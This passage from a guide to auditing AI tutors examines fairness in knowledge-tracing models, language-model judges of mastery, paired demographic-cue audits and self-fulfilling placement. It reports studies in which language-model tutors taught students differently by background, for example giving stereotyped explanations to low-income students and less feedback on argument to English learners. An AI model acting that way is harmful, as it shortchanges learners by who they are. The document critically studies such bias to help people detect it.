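Raising the threshold would protect slow learners but give fast learners practice they don't need. *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* (Tschiatschek, Knobelsdorf and Singla, 2022) instead tests a version of BKT that estimates each learner's speed. It starts by treating "slow" and "fast" as equally likely, revises this after every answer, and carries the estimate from one skill to the next. In simulations, it was no better than ordinary BKT for a single skill. Over 20 skills, both groups learned about 97% of the material, and fast learners needed 120 problems instead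 of 170. Real learners don't come in two known speeds, however, and when the simulation added learners of an intermediate speed, those learners learned 94% of the skills, slightly below the 95% target.

### When the theory of learning is wrong

When Corbett and Anderson introduced BKT, they noticed that it gave weaker students too little practice and stronger students too much. They tried to fix this by adjusting the parameters for each student. This improved predictions of test scores, but in later experiments the weaker students still did worse on the final test, even though the model had classed nearly everyone as having mastered the material.

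One possible reason is that BKT treats learning as all or nothing. Doroudi and Brunskill simulated learners who instead get slightly better with every problem, and fitted BKT to their answers. When BKT declared mastery, slow learners had a 0.49 chance of getting the next question right and fast learners a 0.60 chance. Fitting BKT separately to each group lowered these figures to 0.45 and 0.56, leaving the gap unchanged. Even after five right answers in a row, slow learners had a 0.67 chance and fast learners a 0.76 chance.

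The fitted parameters explain why the bar was so low. BKT can't represent a half-learned skill, so it treats half-trained learners' many mistakes as slips. The slip probability was 0.41, so under the model, someone who has "mastered" the skill gets about four questions in ten wrong. Few people who know a skill fail at it that often. A builder who finds a slip value this high should suspect the model, or the list of skills, before trusting any estimate of mastery.

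Doroudi and Brunskill got both groups to about 0.96 by switching to the additive factor model, which assumes gradual improvement and estimates each learner's level and rate of progress. When they used it on all-or-nothing learners, hardly anyone finished without the skill, but the slow learners got 19 more problems than they needed and the fast ones about ten.

A builder can also create errors by replacing BKT with a neural model but keeping the old threshold. Meng and colleagues point out that BKT estimates the probability that a learner has the skill, while deep knowledge tracing estimates the probability that her next answer will be right. Under the parameters fitted to the mixture, a learner who certainly has the skill answers correctly only 79.7% of the time, so a threshold of 0.95 on her next answer would keep her practising for ever.

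Meng and colleagues compared six models on four public datasets. On data from ASSISTments, a threshold of 0.80 would let learners advance in 88.9% of cases under BKT and in 11.3% under deep knowledge tracing. In the most unequal setting they found, learners with the strongest earlier results advanced 3.26 times as often as those with the weakest. Stricter thresholds did not reliably narrow the gap in how the two groups performed after advancing. Where the gap did narrow, this was partly because so few of the weaker learners had advanced. The researchers applied new rules to old records, so the results can't show how much a particular learner would have gained from extra practice.

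### What an average can hide

The simulations assume that the researcher knows who has the skill, which nobody does with real learners. Stinar and colleagues had to rely on students' answers instead. They studied 8,549 students who used MATHia, Carnegie Learning's maths tutor, which relies on BKT. They compared "emerging readers", the quarter of students whom a separate program rated weakest at reading, with the rest. Across the 50 most-used skills, the average size of BKT's prediction errors was about the same in both groups.

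The errors went in opposite directions, though, which an auditor who looked only at their size would have missed. In 2021–22, the first-answer mastery rate, meaning the share of first attempts that students got right without a hint, was 0.687 for emerging readers and 0.776 for the others. BKT's average predictions were 0.708 and 0.752. It overestimated the weaker readers by about two percentage points and underestimated the others by about as much, the pattern Corbett and Anderson described. The following year's errors went in the same directions but were smaller.

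Gaps on particular skills matter more than differences of two points. BKT predicted lower mastery for emerging readers on 36 of the 50 skills. The gap was less than one percentage point for "geometric transform" and 26 points for "apply exponent". Stinar and colleagues describe these gaps as bias, but a lower prediction is a mistake only if the emerging readers knew more than the model predicted. Their comparison of error rates was also unfavorable to emerging readers on 34 skills. This is better evidence of bias, but it isn't conclusive, because error rates tend to differ whenever two groups differ in how much they know.

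Stinar and colleagues suspect that some skills demand more reading than others. A student who can apply exponents but can't follow the question gets it wrong, and BKT, which doesn't estimate reading ability, treats the mistake as evidence of weaker maths. A school could check by asking the same question in very few words or by reading it aloud. However, the reading program relied on how students did in MATHia's introductory lesson, including their right answers and requests for hints, so some of the "emerging readers" may read well but struggle with the software.

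Neural models have similar problems. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested four of them on nearly 16 million answers from Eedi, a maths platform. All four predicted answers less well for pupils from poorer families, identified by eligibility for free school meals or extra school funding. AUC was 1.8 points lower for these pupils in three of the models and 2.3 points lower in the fourth, the most accurate overall. Differences between boys and girls on Eedi were negligible, but on data from Britain's Open University, three of the four models were significantly worse at predicting women's results. If a vendor finds no bias on one platform, that is therefore weak evidence that its model will be fair on another. Two standard ways of training a model to treat groups alike made almost no difference, and Stinar and colleagues had also found one of them ineffective.

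AUC is also a weak measure of fairness because it measures only how well a model ranks answers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a model can have a high AUC and still overestimate every learner. Tschiatschek and colleagues built a BKT tutor with almost the same AUC for two simulated groups (0.672 and 0.673). With a mastery threshold of 0.95, one group had learned 28.7% of the skills when the tutor stopped, and the other had learned 74.7%. With each group's true parameters, the tutor's AUCs were further apart (0.739 and 0.671), but both groups learned about 96% of the skills. An auditor who required equal AUCs would therefore have chosen the tutor that taught both groups less.

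### Language models as judges of mastery

The language model that Hooshyar and colleagues compared with deep knowledge tracing was Llama 3 8B, a small model that anyone can download. Its AUC was 0.69 as supplied and 0.77 after extra training on learners' answers, against 0.83 for deep knowledge tracing. As supplied, it mostly erred by overestimating learners, predicting success for 80% of their wrong answers. A tutor that relied on it would often declare mastery too early. The extra training cut the 80% to 36%, the same as for deep knowledge tracing.

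The trained language model still did worse than deep knowledge tracing at the start of a learner's record. Among learners with steady results, it got 35.6% of its early predictions wrong, compared with 29.8% for deep knowledge tracing. It also moved its estimate in the wrong direction 45% of the time, for instance by lowering it after a right answer. That is only slightly more often than deep knowledge tracing, at 41%, and not every such move is a fault, since BKT can also raise an estimate after a wrong answer. The size of the jumps is more worrying. From one attempt at a skill to the next, the trained model's estimate moved by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.11 for deep knowledge tracing. Jumps that large could take a learner across a mastery threshold largely by chance.

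Llama's prompts in this experiment gave the quiz number and the name of the skill but not the question itself, which put it at a disadvantage. Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues (2026), in *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate*, gave several newer models the text of the questions and asked them to predict learners' answers on Eedi. Learners got 66.5% of the questions right, so always predicting a correct answer would match that score. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite only equalled it, and GPT-4o-mini scored 58.6%. Three specialised knowledge tracing models scored between 71.8% and 72.8%. A very small Llama model reached 71.0% after extra training on learners' answers, so such training seems to matter more here than general ability.

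*FoundationalASSIST* (2026) notes that solving a problem and predicting how a particular student will answer it take different abilities. These comparisons leave out the strongest models of 2026, which may well predict better. But the 2026 models tested on LongTutor were poor at diagnosing learners' difficulties. A builder who wants a language model to judge mastery should at least show that it beats a program that always predicts success.

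### Learners with little history

New learners are the hardest to judge, and most published accuracy figures are a poor guide to how accurate a model is for them. Bhattacharjee and Wayllace (2026) point out in *MAML-KT* that researchers commonly train a model on every student's early answers and test it on the same students' later ones. The model is then never tested on students it has no data on, though schools get new students every year.

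In *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models*, Zhang, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested models on students whose data had not been used for training, and measured accuracy at each successive answer on four maths skills in ASSISTments. On a learner's first answer, BKT's AUC was 0.482, no better than chance, because BKT gives everyone the same starting estimate for a skill. It rose to 0.681 by the fourth answer and 0.741 by the eighth. Two neural models, which can use a learner's answers on other skills, started at about 0.63 and ended at 0.76. Most of their advantage was in the first two answers.

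A learner who gets everything right can finish a skill in four problems, so BKT may make its quickest decisions while its predictions are still fairly poor. Its AUC was also lower on single-answer multiple-choice questions (0.654) than on fill-in-the-blank questions (0.768), perhaps because guessing is easier. These figures may overstate BKT's accuracy, because the study excluded students who attempted fewer than eight problems on a skill, including any who gave up early.

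Builders can improve the early estimates in several ways. Bhattacharjee and Wayllace trained a model to adjust to a new student after a few answers, and it beat earlier models in nearly all their tests, though they tested it on groups of only 10 to 50 students. Zhang, Guo and Li, in *Fair When Sparse, Accurate When Rich*, added evidence from students' conversations with a chatbot after each problem. Simply adding this evidence slightly lowered the AUC of a deep knowledge tracing model. When they trained the system to vary the weight it gave to conversations, they got small gains on poor starting figures. AUC rose from 0.599 to 0.609 on average, and from 0.540 to 0.566 for the worst-served of ten groups with different amounts of practice.

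A simpler option is to have the model withhold its least certain predictions. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) describes knowledge tracing models that withhold about a fifth of them. The share was similar for boys and girls but rose from 15–18% in the younger school years to 22–29% in the older ones, probably because the questions get harder. When the model withholds a prediction, the tutor could ask another question. An auditor should check which learners get these extra questions, since they take time to answer.

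### How to run the audit

The audit needs a test that the tutor did not use in making its estimate. A language model's opinion of the tutoring is a poor substitute. In *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), an experiment with simulated students, a language-model judge rated 81.3% of the tutoring as successful, but the student could then solve a new problem in only about 42% of cases.

Four new questions per skill, without hints, are enough for a short test. Typed answers are better than multiple choice because they are harder to guess. The auditor should give the test to a random sample of learners as soon as the tutor declares mastery, and to another random sample who are still practising. Without the second sample, the auditor can't detect learners whom the tutor is holding back. Retesting some of the first sample a few weeks later is also useful, because standard BKT assumes that learners never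 forget.

Suppose that three right answers out of four count as a pass. If the guess and slip probabilities are both 0.2, a learner who has the skill passes 82% of the time and one who lacks it passes 3% of the time. Some learners will therefore fail through carelessness, and the raw failure rate will make the tutor look worse than it is. If a share *r* of the learners pass, the share who have the skill is approximately

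$$\frac{r - 0.027}{0.819 - 0.027}$$

If 70% of the learners whom the tutor classed as having mastered the skill pass the test, about 85% of the whole group probably have it. The tutor therefore moved about 15% of them on too early, not 30%. Applying the same formula to the learners who are still practising gives the share whom the tutor is moving on too late. The correction depends on accurate guess and slip values, which may differ between groups. Weak readers, for example, will make more apparent slips on wordy questions.

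The auditor should then work out both error rates for each skill, and within each skill for each group of interest. Reading level and earlier results are good groupings to start with, and family income is worth adding where a school may lawfully use it. Stinar and colleagues note that when two groups differ in how many of their members have a skill, a model can't meet every measure of fairness at once. The auditor should therefore choose the main measure before seeing the results. The share of learners marked "mastered" who lack the skill is a sensible choice, because teachers who see that label rely on the share being small.

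The audit should also split its results by how many answers the tutor had when it decided. It should list learners who finished after four or five problems, learners who took twenty, and learners who quit before any decision in separate rows. It should exclude any learners whose records the builder used to fit the model.

A small sample can hide real errors or show a gap that is due to chance. If a tutor wrongly passes 5.5% of slow learners, a sample of 30 has an 18% chance of containing no errors. To see whether a gap between two groups could be due to chance, the auditor can shuffle the group labels among the learners many times and count how often a gap at least as large appears. Each learner's answers must stay together in the shuffle, because one child's answers are not independent evidence. Testing 50 skills at the 5% level will produce two or three false alarms on average. Dang and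 colleagues ran 44 tests and adjusted their results for this. An auditor can instead repeat the suspicious comparisons with the next term's learners.

The pattern of errors helps identify what to change. If the tutor moves slow learners on too early in most skills, it needs a higher threshold or an estimate of each learner's speed. If the errors are concentrated in one skill, its questions may be faulty, or it may really be two skills. Adak and colleagues observe that learner models are only as good as the units they track, and better statistics won't fix a bad list of skills. If the tutor often moves learners on both too early and too late in the same skill, changing the threshold will reduce one error but increase the other, so the tutor needs better questions or a better model.

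Meng and colleagues recommend judging a threshold by how learners perform after they advance, how many advance, and how much practice they need first. A buyer can ask a vendor for these three figures and the two error rates for each group of learners. The buyer can also ask for new figures whenever the vendor changes the model or the threshold.

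## Checking whether a learner's background changes the teaching

A tutor can estimate two learners' skills equally well and still teach them differently because of who they are. Comparing their lessons won't reveal this, because learners from different backgrounds usually differ in other ways, such as what they already know and how they write. In a paired audit, the auditor runs the same question with the same simulated student twice, changing only one cue about who the student is, such as "native-born" to "immigrant". If the teaching changes more than it does between two identical runs, the cue caused the extra change.

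The method comes from labour economics. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) traces it to studies in which employers replied more often to résumés with White-sounding names than to otherwise identical résumés with Black-sounding names.

A tutor may pick up such cues without anyone intending it. Education Week (2026) points out that a school's learning-management system can pass on background details, and that a language model won't ignore an irrelevant one, such as a Spanish-sounding name, as a teacher can.

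### Five tutors and nine descriptions of a student

*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) ran paired audits on five language models acting as tutors. It used 907 maths questions and 500 each in physics and chemistry, but tested GPT-5-mini on only 30% of them to save money. Llama-3.1-8B always played the student, instructed to act as a struggling, unmotivated teenager who makes mistakes and asks for the answer. Conversations had at most ten turns.

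One sentence in the tutor's instructions described the student in one of nine ways: female or male; native-born or immigrant; a native speaker of English or of another language; or from a low-income, middle-class or high-income family. The simulated student's instructions didn't mention any of this, so any systematic difference had to start with the tutor.

A language model, gpt-oss-120b, then judged every tutor turn on five measures:

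- mistake recognition: whether the tutor responds to the particular mistake the student has just made;
- answer leakage: whether it gives away something the student should have worked out;
- scaffolding: whether it sets a concrete smaller step without answering it itself;
- actionability: whether it leaves the student with something to think through;
- corrective tone: whether it softens a correction, for instance with "not quite".

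To validate the judge, three researchers labelled 180 tutor turns. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they agreed with one another at 0.81 to 1.00, depending on the measure, and the judge agreed with them at 0.79 to 1.00. The judge was weakest on scaffolding and actionability, where it sometimes gave credit for a question that the tutor had answered in the same turn. Zhao and colleagues argue that this leniency affects both groups alike and so can't create a gap between them. But it could hide a gap if a tutor answers its own questions more often for one group.

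Each gap is expressed as a rank-biserial correlation, r. The calculation takes the difference between each question's scores under the two descriptions, ranks these differences by size, ignoring their direction, and adds up the ranks favouring each group. Then r is one group's share of the total minus the other's, so it is 0 if the shares are equal and 1 or −1 if every difference favours the same group. The r furthest from 0 in this experiment was −0.632, meaning that about 82% of the total favoured one group and 18% the other. r measures how consistently the differences favour one group but is a poor measure of how big they are, since a tutor that was very slightly worse for one group on every question would still have an r of 1 or −1.

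Zhao and colleagues dropped the signs and averaged the five measures. Physics had the largest gaps:

| Tutor, physics | First language | Family income | Immigration | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.044 | 0.090 | 0.077 | 0.058 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.081 | 0.156 | 0.096 | 0.187 |
| TutorRL-7B | 0.137 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.142 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 0.281 | 0.111 | 0.216 | 0.032 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.206 | 0.184 | 0.066 | 0.193 |

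With these explicit descriptions, DeepSeek-R1-70B had the two largest gaps in any subject, 0.281 for first language and 0.216 for immigration. Zhao and colleagues conclude that language and immigration matter more than gender and income. Averages over all five tutors and three subjects support this reasonably well for first language, which has a gap of 0.120, compared with 0.102 for income, 0.097 for immigration and 0.084 for gender. Immigration's average gap is smaller than income's, and immigration stands out only because of DeepSeek's results.

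The 0.281 also combines quite different results. Mistake recognition (−0.632) accounts for about 45% of it, while scaffolding (+0.233) and actionability (+0.239) have the opposite sign. DeepSeek therefore addressed one group's mistakes less often but gave that group more concrete steps to work on. Zhao and colleagues don't say which group a negative value favours, so a school can't tell which group to protect.

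### How much of a gap is chance

An average of absolute values will be above zero even for a tutor that ignores the description. Language models rarely give the same reply twice, so some questions will happen to go better under one label and some under the other, and taking absolute values keeps these differences from canceling out. Zhao and colleagues treat 0.10 as the smallest gap that matters in practice, but they don't say how large a gap chance alone would produce.

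It can be estimated. If the label has no effect and the two scores differ on n questions, the average size of r is about

$$\frac{0.92}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Chance alone would produce an average gap of 0.041 with 500 questions and 0.075 with GPT-5-mini's 150. GPT-5-mini's gap of 0.066 for immigration is no larger than one would expect from a tutor that ignored immigration. Its smaller sample would also make it look less fair than the other four models even if it were equally fair. Ties increase the gap expected from chance, because a question with equal scores doesn't count for either side. Ties are probably common, since many scores are rates over a handful of turns. If only 85 questions gave different scores, chance alone would produce an average gap of 0.10.

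DeepSeek's −0.632 is harder to attribute to chance. Even if only 50 questions had given different scores, it would be almost four standard deviations from zero, which is unlikely to happen by chance even once in the study's 300 comparisons of this kind.

The confidence intervals in the tables don't help separate real gaps from noise. Half the width of each interval is 0.10 plus 0.4 times the effect size, capped at 0.28, whether the tutor had 150 questions or 907. Genuine intervals would get narrower with more questions. An auditor who wants to reuse the method should recompute the intervals from the conversations.

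Using a simulated student also limits what the results can show. Llama wrote the same sort of English whatever first language the tutor was told the student had, whereas a real learner's phrasing might change the teaching. The two conversations in a pair also diverge after the tutor's first reply, so by the fifth turn the tutor may be responding to different mistakes. The newest of the five tutors, GPT-5-mini, dates from 2025, so the results are a reason to test a current tutor but don't reliably predict how it will perform.

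### Names, mismatched cues and training to teach

In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues removed the description and gave the tutor only the learner's name: Michael, Jessica, Wei or Ji-Yoon. The average gap was about 0.14 in physics and 0.07 in the other two subjects. It tended to be largest when the names differed in both gender and ethnicity, reaching 0.205 in physics for LLaMA-3.1-8B, though this model had hardly reacted to explicit descriptions. Because there was only one name for each combination of gender and ethnicity, nobody can tell whether a model was responding to Asian women or to the particular name "Ji-Yoon".

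In a third experiment, Zhao and colleagues told both the student and the tutor the student's gender, but sometimes gave them conflicting information. In 11 of the 15 combinations of tutor and subject, the gap between the genders was larger when the cues conflicted. For GPT-5-mini in physics, it rose from 0.165 to 0.290. They take this as evidence that the tutor's handling of gender is a major source of the gaps, and that conflicting cues widen them.

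The gap between girls and boys may be larger when the cues conflict because the two cues have opposite effects, even if the contradiction itself has none. Suppose that telling the student it is female changes a score by s, and telling the tutor that the student is female changes it by t. The gap is roughly s + t when the cues match and roughly s − t when they conflict. The second gap is larger in size whenever s and t have opposite signs. A cleaner test would keep the student's stated gender fixed and change only what the tutor is told.

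One of the five tutors, TutorRL-7B, is a version of Qwen2.5-7B that its developers trained further to teach well, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good behaviour. The gap in corrective tone in physics fell from 0.294 in Qwen2.5-7B to 0.163 in TutorRL-7B, while the gap in mistake recognition rose from 0.150 to 0.212. First-language gaps grew in all three subjects, from 0.069 to 0.144 in maths, for example. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the training moved the bias around without removing it.

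This is broadly right, though the average over all four kinds of background fell slightly, from 0.113 to 0.095, and the gap in mistake recognition nearly halved in chemistry. The comparison also covers only one pair of models. Still, a vendor who says its tutor was specially trained to teach hasn't shown that it teaches everyone alike.

### Explanations and essay feedback

Earlier audits looked at single replies instead of conversations. In *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024) told a model one of 27 characteristics of a student and asked it either to choose among explanations of different difficulty or to write one. Income and disability made the most difference, and sex and race made the least. Some of the written explanations were crude stereotypes. GPT-4o explained exchange rates to a low-income student using the example of swapping apples and oranges, and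 to a high-income student using international business. Models often answered a "Hispanic" student in Spanish, although the request was in English.

The instructions did ask for an explanation suited to the student's "experience and prior knowledge" but gave only the characteristic, which practically encouraged guessing. The bias scores also divide each difference by the spread within its group, so a small gap and a large one can get the same score. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) repeated the choosing task on newer models and found no steady improvement. On its scale, where 1 is fairest, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.67, Claude 4 Sonnet 0.43 and o4-mini, a model built for reasoning, 0.25.

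*Compounding Disadvantage* (Gupta, Patil and colleagues, 2026) compares the reading difficulty of text written for different students, using formulas that express it as a school grade level. On questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, GPT-4o-mini wrote at grade 11.3 for high-income American students and 10.65 for low-income ones. The biggest gap between profiles that combined several traits, such as a disabled student from a poor rural family and a rich student from an elite college, was 2.55 grades. Race, caste and gender mostly had no significant effect.

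An explanation with a higher reading grade isn't necessarily better. Gupta and colleagues print one pair of explanations about a lamp and a capacitor. Both get the capacitor's voltage by subtracting the lamp's voltage from the supply's, which is wrong for alternating current. But the explanation for the poorer student used so many words to define basic terms that it hit the length limit before covering the advanced steps.

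Written feedback shifts in a similar way. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four models comment on the same 600 school essays with different labels attached to the writer. When the label was "English language learner", words such as "spelling", "verb" and "tense" became more common, while "evidence", "argument" and "reasoning" became less common. The 20 words most typical of this label rose from 4.9% of the words counted to 8.7%, an increase of 78%. Tan and colleagues picked those words because they had risen, so the 78% exaggerates how much the feedback changed overall. The direction of the change is still worrying, because the models commented less on the writer's ideas in response to a label that gave no information about the mistakes in the essays. Names alone had weaker and less consistent effects.

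Other studies found less of an effect. In *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025) told six models that an essay came from John at a boys' school, Emily at a girls' school or Alex at a mixed one. Feedback from GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o mini and Llama-3-8B differed detectably, by amounts ranging from small to large. Feedback from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 did not. Du and colleagues also submitted some essays twice unchanged to see how much feedback varies by itself, which is the check that *EduFair-Bench* lacks. However, their method is adapted from Borchers and Shou's and also shuffles together replies to different essays, so it could miss a modest effect. *Investigating Racial Bias in AI-Powered Math Assessments*, by the tutoring charity UPchieve, found no statistically significant racial bias in AI-generated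 scores, but feedback can be unfair even when scores are fair.

Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of cue. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice. They signalled race by name, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement. Changing the kind of cue altered the answers more than changing the race it signalled. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some cues suggested a bias in favour of Black users and others a bias against them. An audit that finds no bias using four names is therefore little evidence about other names or other kinds of cue.

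### Running the audit on a real tutor

Most of these studies tested general-purpose models with a line or two of instructions. A commercial tutor adds its own instructions, stored records and filters, and its vendor can replace the underlying model. *Evaluating an AI Tutor for Bias Across Different Foundation Models* (Vinodh, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) addresses that last point. A buyer should test the finished product, put the cue where it would normally appear, such as in the student record, and repeat the test when the vendor changes the model.

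For each question, the auditor should run the tutor at least twice with the same cue and once with each alternative. The difference between the identical runs shows how much the tutor's responses vary by chance, and only the difference beyond that counts as an effect of the cue. Ideally, the audit uses several kinds of cue and at least a dozen names per group. The auditor should fix the measures in advance, as in an accuracy audit, and report the direction of each result in ordinary units. A head teacher can act on a result such as "The tutor addressed 71% of mistakes when the record said English and 58% when it said another language."

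Finally, a person should read the pairs with the biggest differences and decide whether the teaching should have changed, because a number can only show that it did.

### When a learner's background is a good reason

Some adaptation to background is plainly right. A blind learner needs diagrams described in words, and a learner without reliable internet at home may need exercises that work offline. These adaptations change how learners get to the material without changing the material. It is hard to think of a reason for a learner's gender or family income to change the difficulty of an explanation.

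First language is the hard case, because it can affect how well somebody follows a lesson, and a tutor that ignored this would fail some learners. The weak readers whose maths BKT may misjudge show how easily a language problem can pass for a lack of skill. But a tutor that "helps" by setting easier maths holds the learner back. Suppose the original question is:

"A courier levies a flat charge of £4 plus £1.50 per kilogram. Determine the weight of a consignment costing £13."

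A tutor could rewrite it as "A company sends parcels. Each parcel costs £4, plus £1.50 for each kilogram. One parcel costs £13. How heavy is it?" The learner still has to see that £4 comes off first and that £9 pays for 6 kilograms. If the tutor instead asks, "A parcel costs £1.50 for each kilogram. How much do 6 kilograms cost?", the English is just as simple, but the learner no longer has to solve an equation. The reading formulas that Weissburg and Gupta and their colleagues used can't reliably distinguish these two rewrites.

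A workable rule is that the tutor may change the language used to present a task if the learner still has to take the same steps in the subject and meet the same standard. It should do this only if she has asked for it or has had trouble with the wording. The label "first language: Polish" justifies only an offer of help, because many people whose first language is Polish read English well. The original wording should stay available, since she may meet it in an exam.

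To check the first part, a builder can give both versions to fluent English readers who are still learning the maths. Clearer wording may help them a little, but if they do much better on the simplified version, the rewrite has probably removed some of the maths too. The disclosure test also helps here. A tutor can comfortably tell a learner, "I've used shorter sentences because the wording seemed to be the problem," but a school would not want a parent to read, "I've given you an easier problem because English isn't your first language."

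The rule needs some care where language is part of the subject. The tutor can drop the word "consignment", but it should keep "coefficient" and explain it, because the learner needs that word for later algebra. In an English lesson, difficult vocabulary may be what the learner is there to learn. In essay feedback, extra comments on grammar are fine if the essay has grammatical mistakes and the comments are added to those on the argument. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, they partly replaced comments on the argument.

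## Testing whether a placement makes itself true

A tutor that treats learners from every background alike can still hold some of them back through the level at which it teaches them. Ana, in the earlier example, scored 52 in an easier course and would have scored 68 without the label that put her there. Suppose her tutor teaches algebra at two levels, and the easier one leaves out equations with fractions. Her label comes true in four steps:

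1. Ana makes careless mistakes in the first week, and the tutor's estimate of her ability falls below the cut-off for the standard course.
2. The tutor gives her the easier course.
3. She gets no practice with fractions, so she doesn't learn to handle them, and she has no chance to show that she could have.
4. At the end of term she gets the fraction questions wrong. The estimate stays low, and the tutor starts her at the easier level again.

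A low estimate of a learner's skill becomes more accurate when it leads the tutor to withhold practice, but it stays wrong when the learner has the skill and gets no chance to show it. For example, if Ana's brother teaches her fractions at home, the tutor will go on treating her as unready because it never asks her about them. An occasional harder question would expose that mistake, but it couldn't show what she would have learned in the standard course. Finding that out requires comparing similar learners taught at different levels.

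Placing a learner too low doesn't always make the placement true. She can still move up if the tutor counts good work at the easier level towards that. She is more likely to get stuck if the tutor estimates each skill separately, because right answers on whole-number equations then won't raise its estimate for fractions.

### Why accuracy figures miss it

Suppose a tutor sorts learners into two groups of equal size, "strong" and "weak". When everyone takes the standard course, 80% of the strong group and 50% of the weak group pass the final exam. The builder then moves the weak group to an easier course but keeps the same exam. The last column shows how well the forecasts rank those who pass above those who fail, counting ties as half:

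| Course for the weak group | Strong group passing | Weak group passing | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80% | 50% | 0.66 |
| Easier, and it harms them | 80% | 35% | 0.73 |
| Easier, and it helps them | 80% | 65% | 0.59 |

The harmful course widens the gap between the groups, which makes the forecasts look better, while the helpful course makes them look worse. A builder who judged the courses by AUC would keep the harmful one and drop the helpful one.

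Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) show the same problem in medicine in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. They imagine a hospital that wants to spare dying cancer patients the side effects of radiotherapy, so it treats only those whom a model expects to live longest. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital therefore withdraws treatment from the patients it would have helped. They die sooner, as the model predicted, and its AUC rises. For a simple case with two groups and a treatment that everyone used to get, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if the treatment helps both groups, withdrawing it from the group with the worse forecast never lowers the AUC.

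Checking calibration is a better way to detect a change. A model is calibrated if its forecasts match actual pass rates, so that, for example, half of the learners it gives a 50% chance of passing do pass. In the table, the model forecast 50% for the weak group and only 35% passed, so something has changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model stays calibrated after it starts to guide decisions, those decisions have not changed the groups' results.

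However, a helpful course sets off the same alarm, and retraining the model switches it off. After a harmful course, a model retrained on the new results will forecast 35% for the weak group and be right. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes how models can come to overestimate risk this way, and also describes the reverse. After a helpful course, the retrained model would forecast 65%, and the builder might withdraw the help because the learners seem never to have needed it.

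Comparing the weak group's results before and after the change would show a drop from 50% to 35%, but the exam or the intake may have changed too. Old records also don't show how students would have done in a course they never took. In *A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students* (Bergman, Kopko and Rodriguez, 2021), the researchers therefore had to train their algorithm on students whom colleges had already let into college-level courses. They later found that this nearly doubled the prediction error in English but hardly affected it in maths. A tutor that has always given weak starters the easier course likewise has no data on how they would have done in the harder one.

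Even a perfect forecast of whether a learner will pass wouldn't settle where to place her. If she has a 40% chance of passing when she starts in the standard course, she should be moved only if starting in the easier one would give her a better chance. Bergman and colleagues note that colleges could try to predict the effect of a placement instead of the pass rate, but that they don't seem to do so in practice.

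### Seven New York colleges

American community colleges admit almost anyone who has finished high school. Many then use a test to decide who can start college-level maths or English and who must first take a developmental course, which costs money but earns no credit towards a degree. *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Multiple Measures Assessment* (Kopko, Daniels and Cullinan, 2023; journal version 2025) followed 12,796 students at seven such colleges in New York for four and a half years.

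The students took the usual placement test, and the researchers randomly assigned them to one of two placement systems. One used the test alone. The other used an algorithm to forecast each student's chance of getting at least a C in the college course, based on test scores and information such as high school grades and the time since the student left school. Each college chose the lowest chance it would accept. In maths this ranged from 26% to 73%, so a student with a 50% forecast could start college maths at one college but not at another.

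Because the researchers knew what both systems would recommend for every student, they could pick out the students on whom the systems disagreed. For these students, the assigned system determined the course placement. A student with good grades and a poor test score, for instance, was placed straight into college maths by the algorithm but into a developmental course by the test. The table compares such students after nine terms. "Direct" students could start the college course at once, while "delayed" students had to take the developmental course first.

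| Students on whom the systems disagreed | Number | Enrolled in college course: direct / delayed | Completed it with C or better: direct / delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, algorithm placed them higher | 1,591 | 69% / 54% | 47.5% / 39.9% |
| Maths, algorithm placed them lower | 944 | 78% / 62% | 44.7% / 39.5% |
| English, algorithm placed them higher | 4,596 | 78% / 64% | 53.3% / 46.2% |
| English, algorithm placed them lower | 740 | 83% / 71% | 45.2% / 38.7% |

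In all four rows, students did better when they could start the college course at once. Students the algorithm moved up gained about 8 percentage points in maths and 7 in English. Those it moved down lost about 5 points in maths and 6.5 in English, though neither loss is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The algorithm's forecasts were better than the test's. Bergman and colleagues, who analysed an earlier phase of the same trial, compared students whom only the algorithm would have let into the college course with students whom only the test would have let in. The algorithm's group had a higher pass rate, by 10 percentage points in maths and 12 in English. So the students the algorithm moved down were less likely to pass, but moving them down still seems to have hurt them.

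Of the students whom the algorithm moved down in maths, 60.5% had not completed the college course after nine terms. Without the move, 55.3% would still not have completed it, so the placement accounts, on balance, for about one in twelve of these failures. A college that looked only at its records might take all of the failures as proof that the algorithm was right, including those the placement caused.

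Comparing all students under the two systems would have hidden most of these effects. In maths, the algorithm moved only 16% of students up and 10% down. A gain of 7.6 points for the first group and a loss of 5.2 points for the second come to an average gain of about 0.7 points across all students, which is too small to detect even in a trial this large. Kopko and colleagues found no significant gain in maths completion across all students after the first term.

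### How far the New York results carry over

The trial changed the students' courses as well as their labels. A developmental course takes a term or more and costs tuition, and students knew which course they had been given, so the results measure the combined effect of the label, the course, and the time and tuition it takes. Kopko and colleagues suggest that starting in the college course may build confidence, because the students whom the algorithm moved up in maths were also more likely to take a second college maths course (42% against 32%). But starting the first course earlier could also explain that difference.

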